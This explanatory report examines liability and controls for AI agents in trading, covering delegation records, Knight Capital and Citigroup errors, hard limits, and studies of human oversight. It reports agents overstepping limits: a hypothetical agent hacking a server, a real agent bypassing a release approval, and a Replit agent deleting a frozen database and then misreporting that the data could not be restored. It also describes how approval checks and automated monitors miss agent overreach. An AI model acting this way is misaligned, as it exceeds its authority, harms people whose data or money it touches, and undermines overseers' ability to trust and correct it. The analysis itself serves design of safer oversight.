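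The percentages are a judgement, and someone else might reasonably set the research supplier's share at 20% or 40%. Different facts could change that share much more. If another customer had reported the same error and the supplier had told nobody, it should probably pay most of the loss. The supplier should pay very little if it had warned the firm in writing to check the agent's figures before putting them into any order.

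The developer of the language model pays nothing in this division, because it sold a general product and knew nothing about the fund. Some members of the working group would expect developers only to test for general risks, such as invented facts and leaked data, since they cannot anticipate every use of a model. Others replied that developers have the most control over the model, so they should build in stronger safeguards and tell the companies further along the chain more about its weaknesses.

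### One order and its delegation record

Dividing a loss by control requires evidence of who controlled what. A delegation record is a tamper-evident record of who gave which authority to whom, within what limits and for how long. If the firm had set one up before the sale, it might have worked like this:

1. The head of trading signs a grant that lets the portfolio manager deal for the fund until the end of the year.
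2. The portfolio manager signs a grant to the executing agent. It names the fund and the company, and permits the agent to sell up to 40,000 shares at no less than $48 each before 4 p.m. that day.
3. The executing agent asks the sizing agent for an order, and gives it permission to write a draft but not to send one. The sizing agent lets the research agent read a single document.
4. The sizing agent writes its draft to the order management system, using an access token that also identifies who is behind the request.
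5. Before release, ordinary software checks the order against the portfolio manager's grant. The order is for 4,000,000 shares and the grant is for 40,000, so the software rejects it.

The third step depends on each agent passing on less authority than it holds. Tomašev and colleagues suggest access tokens to which every holder can add restrictions. If the executing agent limits a token to drafts for one company's shares, the sizing agent can limit it further but can't turn it into permission to send an order. They note that MCP, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has no built-in way to add such restrictions. It gives an agent full use of a tool or none, and it doesn't address liability.

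For the fourth step, an internet standard called RFC 8693 already describes a suitable token. The token can name the portfolio manager as the person on whose behalf the request is made, the sizing agent as the current actor, and, nested inside that entry, the executing agent that acted before it. An investigator could read the whole chain from one token. But under the standard, the receiving system does not consider the earlier actors when it decides whether to allow the request. Their names are included for information only.

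Payments can have a similar record. AP2, a payment protocol for agents, uses signed mandates to authorize an agent to spend on someone's behalf. A $500 mandate would let the research agent buy market data and would cap the firm's loss on the purchase. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AP2 does not check whether the seller did the work, cannot hold the money until the work is done, and has no built-in way to get the money back.

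The firm must also be able to withdraw a grant. Tomašev and colleagues would cancel permissions along the whole chain as soon as an agent behaved suspiciously. For a share sale, this works only if the software checks the grant before selling each slice. Some systems accept a token until it expires, even if the issuer has withdrawn the grant, so a trading token should probably last minutes rather than days.

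### What the record can prove

The record stopped the order in this example because the portfolio manager signed for 40,000 shares before the agents began work. If the manager had instead created the grant by clicking on the finished draft, the grant would have been for 4,000,000 shares, and every later check would have passed.

A delegation record shows who was permitted to do what, but not who caused an error. The research agent had permission to read the document and pass on a figure, and that is what it did. To find the mistake, an investigator would need the document, the messages between the agents and the version of each agent that was running. Even then, it can be hard to identify the faulty agent.

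Signed statements about the quality of the work have the same limitation. Tomašev and colleagues imagine one agent certifying that another finished its task with a quality score of 0.87. The signature proves that the first agent issued the score, but the score may be wrong. They suggest that an independent body certify how each agent checks the others, which would help if the certifier tested those checks on difficult documents.

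Good records of permission could distort the division of blame. A signature is much easier to find than the cause of a misreading, so the firm might stop investigating once it has found a signature.

### Whose agent it is

A delegation record is also not much use if nobody can tell whose agent used it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, point out that a digital key proves only that someone has the key. A broker that receives a correctly signed order cannot tell from the key who is operating the agent, or whether somebody has replaced its software.

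Their system, which they have prototyped, would tie an agent to its user in three ways. The agent checks its operator's biometrics, such as a face or fingerprint, before it will work. A public blockchain records which user the agent belongs to. The agent then produces a cryptographic proof that the program it is running matches the one its user registered, without revealing the program. In their example, a person's agent buys a laptop from a merchant's agent, and each can check the other before any money moves.

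This would help if a thief used a stolen key to sell the fund's shares, but it would not have helped with the misread unit, because the research agent could have proved it was running the right program and still got the figure wrong. A biometric check also fits a person's shopping agent better than a dealing desk, where several people may share responsibility for an agent that runs all day.

Lin and colleagues argue that agents should always be tied to a person or organization that answers for them. Financial regulators would probably want something similar. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities, and people in the industry call the equivalent for agents "know your agent". Michael Selig, who chairs the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, said in May 2026 that his agency may introduce rules on the use of AI by exchanges and other firms it regulates (Corso, *CFTC's Selig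 Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*, 2026).

### Suppliers under the EU's revised product liability law

The European Union has gone furthest in making suppliers answer directly to the people their software harms. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was careful. According to IMDA, the directive covers AI systems that enter the market or come into service after 9 December 2026. Member states implement it through national law.

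The directive makes liability follow control along the chain in several ways. The maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the finished product, so a victim might be able to claim from the developer of a model that a supplier built into its agent. If both are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from either and leave the companies to divide it. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product, but not if the defect came from a software update under its control.

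Victims also get help with evidence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows about the product, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving one, provided that a defect is at least likely. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

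The fund would recover nothing under this directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for harms such as injury, property damage, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. A purely financial loss doesn't qualify. If an agent deleted a company's customer database, the company would have no claim either, but a person whose agent destroyed their family photographs might.

### Singapore and the losses nobody foresaw

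Singapore has no comparable law for AI, and IMDA's working group advised against enacting one without further study. The group had more than 20 members from government, universities, law firms and industry, who met between March and May 2026. Most thought contract law and negligence could deal with many cases involving agents, perhaps with some adaptation. The paper makes no specific policy recommendations.

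The members were more worried about how these laws would work in practice. A contract generally binds only the parties who signed it, so it does little for an outsider harmed by an agent. Parties with more bargaining power can also pass the risk along the chain. A developer can warn its customers that agents behave unexpectedly, its customers can repeat the warning to theirs, and the user at the end may have accepted a risk that they could neither understand nor prevent. The group wanted further study of what limits such disclaimers should have. It also suggested looking at simpler ways to settle disputes and legal presumptions that would reduce what victims have to prove.

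It found no agreed answer for losses that happen even though everyone took suitable precautions. Some members compared an agent's unexpected behaviour to water escaping from a reservoir. In a nineteenth-century English case, a reservoir's owner had to pay for the damage from such an escape even though he had not been negligent. Others did not want the law to treat agents as dangerous things.

In the paper's hypothetical case, as retold by The Business Times, a user asks her assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The agent can't reach her data because a server is down for maintenance, so it hacks the server and leaks other people's personal information. Its reasoning trail shows that it would normally have asked her first, but she was asleep and the class might have filled up.

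Nobody in the story told the agent to hack anything, but such behaviour is becoming harder to call unforeseeable. One member of the group described a real agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering's approval to release the fix. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval and released the fix. Some members argued that because agents are known to act unexpectedly, everyone who develops, deploys or uses one has accepted some of that risk, particularly if they chose to give it more freedom.

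For losses that really are unforeseeable, IMDA suggests considering how open each party was about the risks, whether those who benefit also carry the risk, and how reasonable it was to rely on the agent. In the midnight case, the user hoped to get a place in a class, and the companies behind the agent presumably earned money from it. The people whose information leaked gained nothing from the agent and had no control over it, so on this view they should bear none of the loss.

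## The view that authority should be limited before blame is assigned

On this view, the first duty is to limit the irreversible actions an agent can take, because assigning blame afterward can't undo them. Everyone involved may be more careful next time, but the fund can't get back the 600,000 shares, whoever pays the $840,000. Compensation may not help a patient who took the wrong drug. Once those limits are set, blame concerns only the losses they fail to prevent.

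The case for limiting authority first is strongest where mistakes are hard to predict. A rule that this fund never sells more than $5 million of shares in one order would have prevented a $200 million sale even if nobody had anticipated that a unit could be misread. The rule works equally well against a typing error, a stolen key or a bad model update, and ordinary software can enforce it without knowing which of these occurred.

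A limit also doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argued that it is probably unrealistic to expect a person to check everything agents do. In the same speech, *Agents of change*, given to the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June, she added that existing regulatory frameworks weren't designed for autonomous agents and that finance may need more sophisticated ones. She did not propose replacing approval with limits, but if people can't approve every action, something else has to restrict the actions they don't review.

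### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

The best evidence for this view comes from a case that did not involve AI. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its own software. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

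The fault was in a router called SMARS. It received customers' orders from other parts of Knight's system and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled them, much as the executing agent does in the share sale. The fault developed over nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded for each customer order and told it when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
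3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme for retail orders. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.
4. On 1 August seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges because nothing told it that a customer's order was complete.

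In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own and would have to buy.

Another part of Knight's system had detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information back to the router. The orders themselves were correct, unlike the number that one agent passes to the next in the share sale. The same kind of check could have caught both errors, by comparing the orders about to go to the market with what the customer or portfolio manager had requested. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control of this sort at the router.

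Knight's staff had some warning. Before the market opened at 9.30 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails containing the router's name and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. At the open, senior employees could see positions building up on the firm's main risk monitor. But the monitor was not connected to order entry, so it could not stop orders. It also sent no automatic alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy, and did not display the limits, so viewers had to know them already.

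The unwanted shares were collecting in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any control that could block an order.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians searched for the problem while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

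Ten months earlier, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in a live market. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticized it for not asking whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause. A working limit on the firm's total exposure could have contained the losses from the router even if nobody had predicted what would happen to Power Peg.

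### Who paid, and which trades stood

More than 14 months after the accident, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013). The SEC also censured the firm and made it hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The firm was the only respondent, so the order imposed no penalty on the technician who missed the server, the people who had left the old code in place, or the chief executive, whose certification of the controls was defective.

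The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss and far less than Knight's shareholders had already lost. The share price fell 32% on the day of the accident and another 63% the next day, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012), so the firm lost about three-quarters of its market value in two days. The prospect of a larger fine would probably not have given Knight a much stronger reason to avoid the accident.

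The firm also could not undo most of the trades. The NYSE found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, and only those at least 30% above or below the opening price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012). Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* (2012) reports that the exchange cancelled trades in KWK stock at $5.91 or more, so a mistaken purchase at $5.90 stood.

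Exchanges had been even less generous after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when some shares briefly traded for a cent. They cancelled trades only if the price had moved by more than 60%, as the Los Angeles Times' *‘Clearly erroneous’ trades to be canceled after some stocks dive to pennies* (2010) reported. Nasdaq's rule covered prices "substantially inconsistent with the market price at the time of execution", according to Treasury & Risk's *Nasdaq Cancels Some Trades* (2012).

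Cancelling so few trades makes sense because the other party to a trade may already have resold the shares or hedged the risk. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC in 2012, said that clear rules on which trades the exchanges could break had given the market certainty, according to CMS's *SEC* (2012). In the EU and the UK, trading venues must set their own cancellation policy, including its timing, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017).

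These American rules tested the price, so they would not have helped the fund, whose mistake was in the quantity.

### Limits on price, size and total exposure

The SEC rule that Knight broke, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker's controls to check the price and size of each order. The controls must also reject orders that look like duplicates and orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital threshold.

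The European counterpart is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. Before an investment firm deploys a trading algorithm, it must limit the number of securities the algorithm trades, the number of venues it uses, its positions, and the price, value and number of its orders. Once trading starts, the firm must block orders with an abnormal price, value or volume, and cap the number of messages it sends to an exchange. RTS 6 also requires a control that counts how many times a strategy has run, which should catch faults like Power Peg. After a set number of repetitions, the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

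The asset manager need not rely on its broker's limits, and could adopt similar controls for its own agents:

| Control | Possible setting | What it would stop | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one order | $5 million | The $200 million order | 50 orders of $4 million each |
| Total sales in a day | $10 million | The third of those 50 orders | A mistaken sale of up to $10 million |
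| Lowest price | $49.50 | Slices priced more than 1% below $50 | An oversized sale that barely moves the price |
| Orders per minute | 20 | A fault that keeps repeating an order | One very large order |

The $5 million limit alone would keep the order for 4,000,000 shares from reaching the market. But the sizing agent could draft the sale as 50 orders of $4 million, or split the order after it was rejected. Each part would be within the limit, and together they would sell the same $200 million of shares.

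A daily total of $10 million closes that route. The first two orders go through and the software rejects the third, because it would bring the total to $12 million. The fund has then sold $8 million of shares, or 160,000, which is 120,000 more than it intended. At the prices in the original case, the loss is

120,000 × ($50.50 − $49.00) = $180,000.

It would probably be lower, since a smaller sale would not push the price down as far.

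Whether the cap works depends on how the software calculates the total. If it counts only completed sales, an agent can send all 50 orders before the first one is filled, while the total is still zero. Knight's position limits had this weakness because they didn't count outstanding orders. RTS 6 requires firms to count each order as soon as they send it. The total also has to cover every route to the market. If the agent can trade through two brokers, and each applies its own $10 million cap, the agent can sell $20 million. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, which collects findings from its inspections, lists brokers' failure to consider their separate control systems together as a recurring problem.

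An order can be within all of these limits and still be wrong. If the portfolio manager had wanted to sell 400 shares, the same misreading would have produced an order for 40,000, worth $2 million, which could have passed every check in the table. The fund would still need a person or software to compare the order with what the manager intended.

A hard block rejects an action outright, while a soft block displays a warning that the user can override. An agent should face only hard blocks, because an agent that can dismiss a warning is in effect choosing its own limit. A fund may occasionally have good reason to sell more than its limit allows. RTS 6 lets a firm submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, for that trade only, once the risk management function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

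### Kill switches and delays

A kill switch immediately cancels pending actions and blocks new ones. Under RTS 6, a firm must be able to withdraw immediately any or all of its orders still waiting at an exchange. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, since otherwise it could only stop everything. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's markets regulator, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order, though the firm does not need a single button connected to all its systems. With an AI agent, the firm would also have to revoke the trading key, or the agent might send its orders again.

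The switch can't undo trades that have already happened, so its value depends on speed. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute of the accident. RTS 6 requires a firm's monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds, but a person then has to read it, decide whether it is serious and find out who may stop the trading. It is better for software to stop the agent automatically when the agent reaches a limit. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, one of the failings the SEC identified was the lack of controls to halt a system in response to its own aberrant behaviour. Knight had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

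Stopping an agent can cause losses too. If the switch stops it after it has sold one company's shares but before it has bought another's, the fund misses any rise in the shares it meant to own. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and to plan how they will manage the positions left behind. For the asset manager, that means having a trader on duty who can finish the trades by hand.

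Another approach is to delay the commitment point. The firm could hold every order above $1 million for ten minutes after approval and send the dealing desk a notice with a button to cancel the order. A second agent could use that time to reread the document and catch a misread unit, which waiting alone wouldn't reveal. The delay can cost the firm money when prices are moving, so it suits payments to new recipients and deletions of data better than urgent trades. A storage system can hide deleted records immediately and destroy them a week later, which requires little more than extra disk space.

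### When every firm stays within its limits

A firm can limit only its own agents. Suppose 40 asset managers use the same research agent, and it misreads a document about a company for all of them. Each could sell $5 million of the company's shares without breaching its own limits, and together they would sell $200 million.

Breeden warned that agents responding in the same way to the same triggers could make markets more volatile under stress. She asked, as a research question rather than a proposal, whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England, the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank are experimenting with simulations to find out which features of agents encourage herd behaviour.

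Exchanges already pause trading when prices swing sharply, but this protects the market more than the firm that made the mistake. The NYSE said its circuit breakers operated normally on the day of Knight's accident. Because they responded to price movements, Knight could build up billions of dollars of unwanted positions in many stocks whose prices did not move enough to trigger a pause. A market-wide switch for AI agents would stop even those that were working properly, including any that were buying while the others sold.

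Breeden noted that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. That is somewhat reassuring, but in the share sale, a research agent increased the amount from $2 million to $200 million.

### A bot's wallet and a company's database

Outside regulated markets, an agent often has only the limits its owner thought to set. Within three days of going live, the bot Lobstar Wilde gave away everything it held while trying to tip a stranger, according to Boston 25 News. The outlet notes that the bot was not a customer of any of the retail trading platforms, so none of their safeguards applied to it.

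A separately funded account would have been enough to limit the loss. If the bot had paid its tips from a wallet containing $500 and had no key to the rest of the money, its largest possible tip would have been $500. But the balance of such a wallet can grow. According to the bot, its holdings had grown fivefold by the time it gave them away, so an owner willing to risk the original sum was soon risking far more. A person or a simple program has to regularly move the surplus out of the agent's reach.

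Money is not always the right unit for a limit. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted the application's live database, which by Lemkin's account held data on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent ran the destructive commands even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. It then told him that it could not restore the data, but when he tried, the restoration worked.

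Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, like the order to Lobstar Wilde to "make no mistakes", and the agent still had credentials that let it delete the data. Limiting its authority would have meant restricting those credentials. The agent could have had full control of a test copy and read-only access to the live database, with a person making any changes there. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company said it would automatically separate customers' development databases from their production databases.

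The agent was also wrong about whether the deletion was reversible. Here the mistake was harmless, but an agent could just as easily believe that a backup existed when it didn't. The firm should therefore decide in advance which kinds of action count as irreversible, rather than leaving the agent to judge each time.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

An agent's limits can change over time. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, eventually without a doctor approving each one. At first the software could only renew existing prescriptions, and only for about 190 common drugs. The list excluded painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and injections. In uncertain cases, the software was supposed to refer the patient to a doctor.

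The system's authority was to widen separately for each class of drug. A doctor would review the first 250 renewals in a class before they took effect, and after that the system could renew drugs in that class on its own. A good record with blood pressure tablets would not allow it to renew antidepressants unsupervised. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance for the system, which addressed who would pay if the limits were not enough.

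If the doctors find no errors in the 250 renewals they review, and would have noticed any that occurred, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1.2%. This is useful evidence that the system is not often wrong, but 250 renewals are too few to reliably reveal rare mistakes. A system that makes one serious error in every 1,000 renewals has a 78% chance of making none in 250. If it then handled 100,000 renewals alone, it would make about 100 such errors. Doctors would have to keep checking samples after the first stage, and a pharmacist may still catch some of the mistakes before the patient takes the drug.

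The asset manager could introduce its agents in the same way. A person would approve each of the first 250 orders, and the firm would cap the daily total at $500,000. If the record was good, the firm could drop the approval for small orders and raise the cap in steps. But the firm would learn very little from 250 sales of $50,000 about how an agent would sell $5 million of shares, because small orders barely affect the price. The firm should also go back a stage whenever the developer updates the model.

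### Who set the limit

An obvious objection is that limits only move the question of who should answer. If whoever set the limit at $5 million had set it at $250 million, the oversized order would have gone out, and the argument would then be about whether they should answer for it.

Firms often set their limits badly. FINRA found brokers whose limits were unreasonable for their type of business, and others that could not show why theirs were reasonable. Some had no adequate procedure for changing limits during the day, so staff could raise them without approval, or a temporary increase could stay in place after it was no longer needed. Some had let an exchange or trading platform set the limits. In Britain, an FCA review of firms that trade with their own money found that most understood RTS 6 well but that their compliance with it varied significantly, according to CMS's *FCA*.

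Heads of trading also face steady pressure to set limits too high. A portfolio manager complains the same morning a limit blocks a good order, but nobody notices that a limit is too generous until an oversized order arrives. A head of trading who hears only the complaints will tend to raise the limit a little each time.

Even so, this question is easier to answer than the original one. The portfolio manager may have had about a minute to approve the order, with only what was on the screen. The person who sets a limit can take a week, look at every sale the fund has made in five years, and write down the reasons. An investigator can later read those reasons and judge whether a competent person would have accepted them, without working out why a language model misread a document. This is probably also fairer to the person who set the limit, because they answer for a decision they actually made.

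The trading rules already specify who sets the limits. The SEC's rule requires a broker to keep its financial limits under its own direct and exclusive control. Under RTS 6, a firm that gives clients direct electronic access to a market must apply its own limits to their orders, and only that firm may set or change them. Inside the asset manager, the head of trading could propose a limit and the risk department could approve it, while the portfolio manager and the agents would have no way to raise it.

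It is less clear how regulators will apply these rules to AI. ESMA (2026) published a briefing for national regulators in February, partly because they had been supervising pre-trade controls in different ways. The briefing draws on a review that followed the 2022 crash in Nordic shares, which a Citigroup trader's mistaken order set off. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II*, regulators should assess how firms take account of AI in their annual self-assessments, and firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The asset manager may find it hard to explain this for an agent it bought from a supplier, but it would find it much easier to show that the agent could not sell more than $10 million of shares in a day.

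Limits don't prevent every loss. With both caps in place, the fund in the example is still $180,000 short, and one of the other views is needed to settle who makes that up. But the firm can estimate the worst case before it switches the agents on. If buying shares back costs about 3% of their value, as it did here, a day in which every sale was a mistake would cost about $300,000 under the $10 million cap, which the firm can insure or set aside. The same cap on blockchain transfers would put the whole $10 million at risk, so the limit there would have to be far lower.

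## Whether an approver can catch a bad action in time

When a wrong order is within every limit, it may be up to the approver to stop it. How much approvers can fairly answer for depends on how often they notice such orders. The evidence suggests they often miss them, especially when they have many requests to get through and nothing on the screen looks unusual.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

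On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. The fullest accounts are the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, insurers and the largest investment firms.

The broker had received a request to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader wanted to hedge part of the risk. The spreadsheet tool that could have calculated the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the order by hand. One field took a dollar value and another took a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, and each unit was worth more than $7,600. The order system then built a basket of 349 stocks from 13 countries.

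The trader then clicked past the mistake on three screens:

1. The order screen had a field that normally displayed the basket's value. Its price feed was down, so the software used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and clicked "Execute". Other fields on the screen gave the correct total, but the trader checked only this one.
2. A warning box listed 711 messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Hard blocks accounted for 65 of them and soft blocks for the rest. The box offered "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and the trader overrode the soft warnings together without reading the whole list. One warning concerned the size of the whole basket, but it was at the bottom and gave no figure, because the market data was missing.
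3. A "Final Trade Confirmation" box, which only the FCA describes, gave the number of orders that remained and their total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

Automatic controls stopped most of the basket, some of them before the selling began and some during it:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
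| Sent on after the final confirmation | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to an algorithm that spreads sales over the day | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended while selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to sell when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares outside the UK had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

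The FCA does not explain why the trader accepted a total nearly 3,400 times the intended one. The trader probably believed they had already checked the size. Neither notice mentions any step that made the trader re-enter the intended value or compared that value with the total, so clearing the last box took only another click.

Two other teams could have noticed the trader's order. The team that normally monitored the firm's own orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it escalated none of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market fell, that desk was phoning colleagues and reading newswires to find out why. The other team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

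The trader found the mistake at 09:07, while checking that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The trader expected the risk screen to show an exposure of about $1.1 billion, but it showed $800 million in the opposite direction, and the figure was growing. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10, about 14 minutes after the selling began.

### Why the regulators fined the firm

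Both regulators thought the firm should have been ready for a typing mistake. The main failing was that the London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had one from May 2013. The FCA based its fine on the revenue that the desks using the order system had earned since that month.

The PRA also criticised the firm for letting traders override warnings they had not read and for setting the limit on a single stock at $2 billion. Another control suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by 15%. The firm had raised that threshold from 5% when the pandemic unsettled markets in March 2020, and had not reviewed it since. The PRA added that it had repeatedly given the firm feedback about its poor trading controls, and that the firm had tested its systems individually but not how an order passed between them.

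The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. Neither notice penalises the trader.

Within two weeks the firm had given the London desk a $4 billion limit on each basket, the same as New York's. This limit would have stopped the order, but it is 69 times what the trader meant to sell. To catch smaller mistakes, the firm still relies partly on tighter limits for individual stocks and on people reading the screen.

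A person made the original error here, so the case is evidence about warnings and about people checking their own work, but it does not show how well someone reviews an agent's proposal. An approver seeing the order for the first time might do better because they have not already convinced themselves that the figure is right, or worse because they know less about where it came from.

### Experiments with people checking agents

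Psychologists studied this problem long before language models existed. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that when routine work is automated, the people left to supervise it lose the practice they need to step in. Later researchers found that people monitor a machine less closely once it has proved reliable. They also documented automation bias, which overseers should stay alert to under the EU's AI Act.

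Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people oversee a coding agent. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, test it or ask the agent about it before handing it over. The code also had to pass automatic checks, which the researchers warned did not cover every requirement. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the checks.

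Participants fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). In four others, they recognised the mistake but failed to fix it. An approver only has to refuse bad work, not repair it, so it seems fair to count those four as well, which gives 32 of 71 (45%).

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five of the 71 tasks, participants produced evidence of the mistake but did not recognise it.

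They also rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the mistake in place. A firm therefore can't identify weak approvals by asking its approvers how sure they are.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden mistakes. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the mistake, but they may have spent some of that time making the repair.

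Attention seemed to fade quickly after a success. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came right after a task whose checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive because only six people saw the tasks in the second order. Results also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so they don't establish a general detection rate.

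Detection was far lower in a larger experiment that more closely resembled clicking through approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of the company's coding agent with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is warning fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to requests because nearly all the previous ones were harmless.

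Anthropic ran an automated check on the same commands that blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed. Adding human approval would therefore have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The company published these results to support making the automated check the default in place of manual approval. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. The planted commands may also have been easier for the automated check to catch, because they were dangerous whatever the user wanted.

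The check did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees had authorised, missing 17% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A misread unit could be even harder to catch, because selling 4,000,000 shares is ordinary if the fund wants to sell them. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

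Both experiments show that people miss many of an agent's mistakes. Neither included a group that did the same work without an agent, so they don't show whether those people would have made fewer mistakes working alone.

### Explanations, time pressure and accountability

Better explanations may not make approvers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. When the screen listed the agent's steps with summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

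An approver who is more confident but no more accurate may be worse than one who knows they are guessing. Showing the intended quantity next to the quantity in the order might still help on a dealing desk, since participants tested the new display on question-answering tasks, not orders.

The evidence on time pressure comes mostly from interviews. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment, and some said they checked less when they were in a hurry or the task seemed unimportant. The experiment did not compare people who had more time with people who had less.

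None of these experiments compared reviewers who were told they would have to explain a miss with reviewers who were not. One of the programmers said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more serious work more carefully. Reviewers might therefore catch more errors on a dealing desk, although the Citigroup trader had real money at stake and still clicked through the warnings.

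### How often users approve what agents ask

Outside the laboratory, users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all of its requests for permission. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93%, then put it at 97% in August 2026. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They appear to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may work for code they can correct later, but once the agent has sent a payment, it is too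 late to interrupt.

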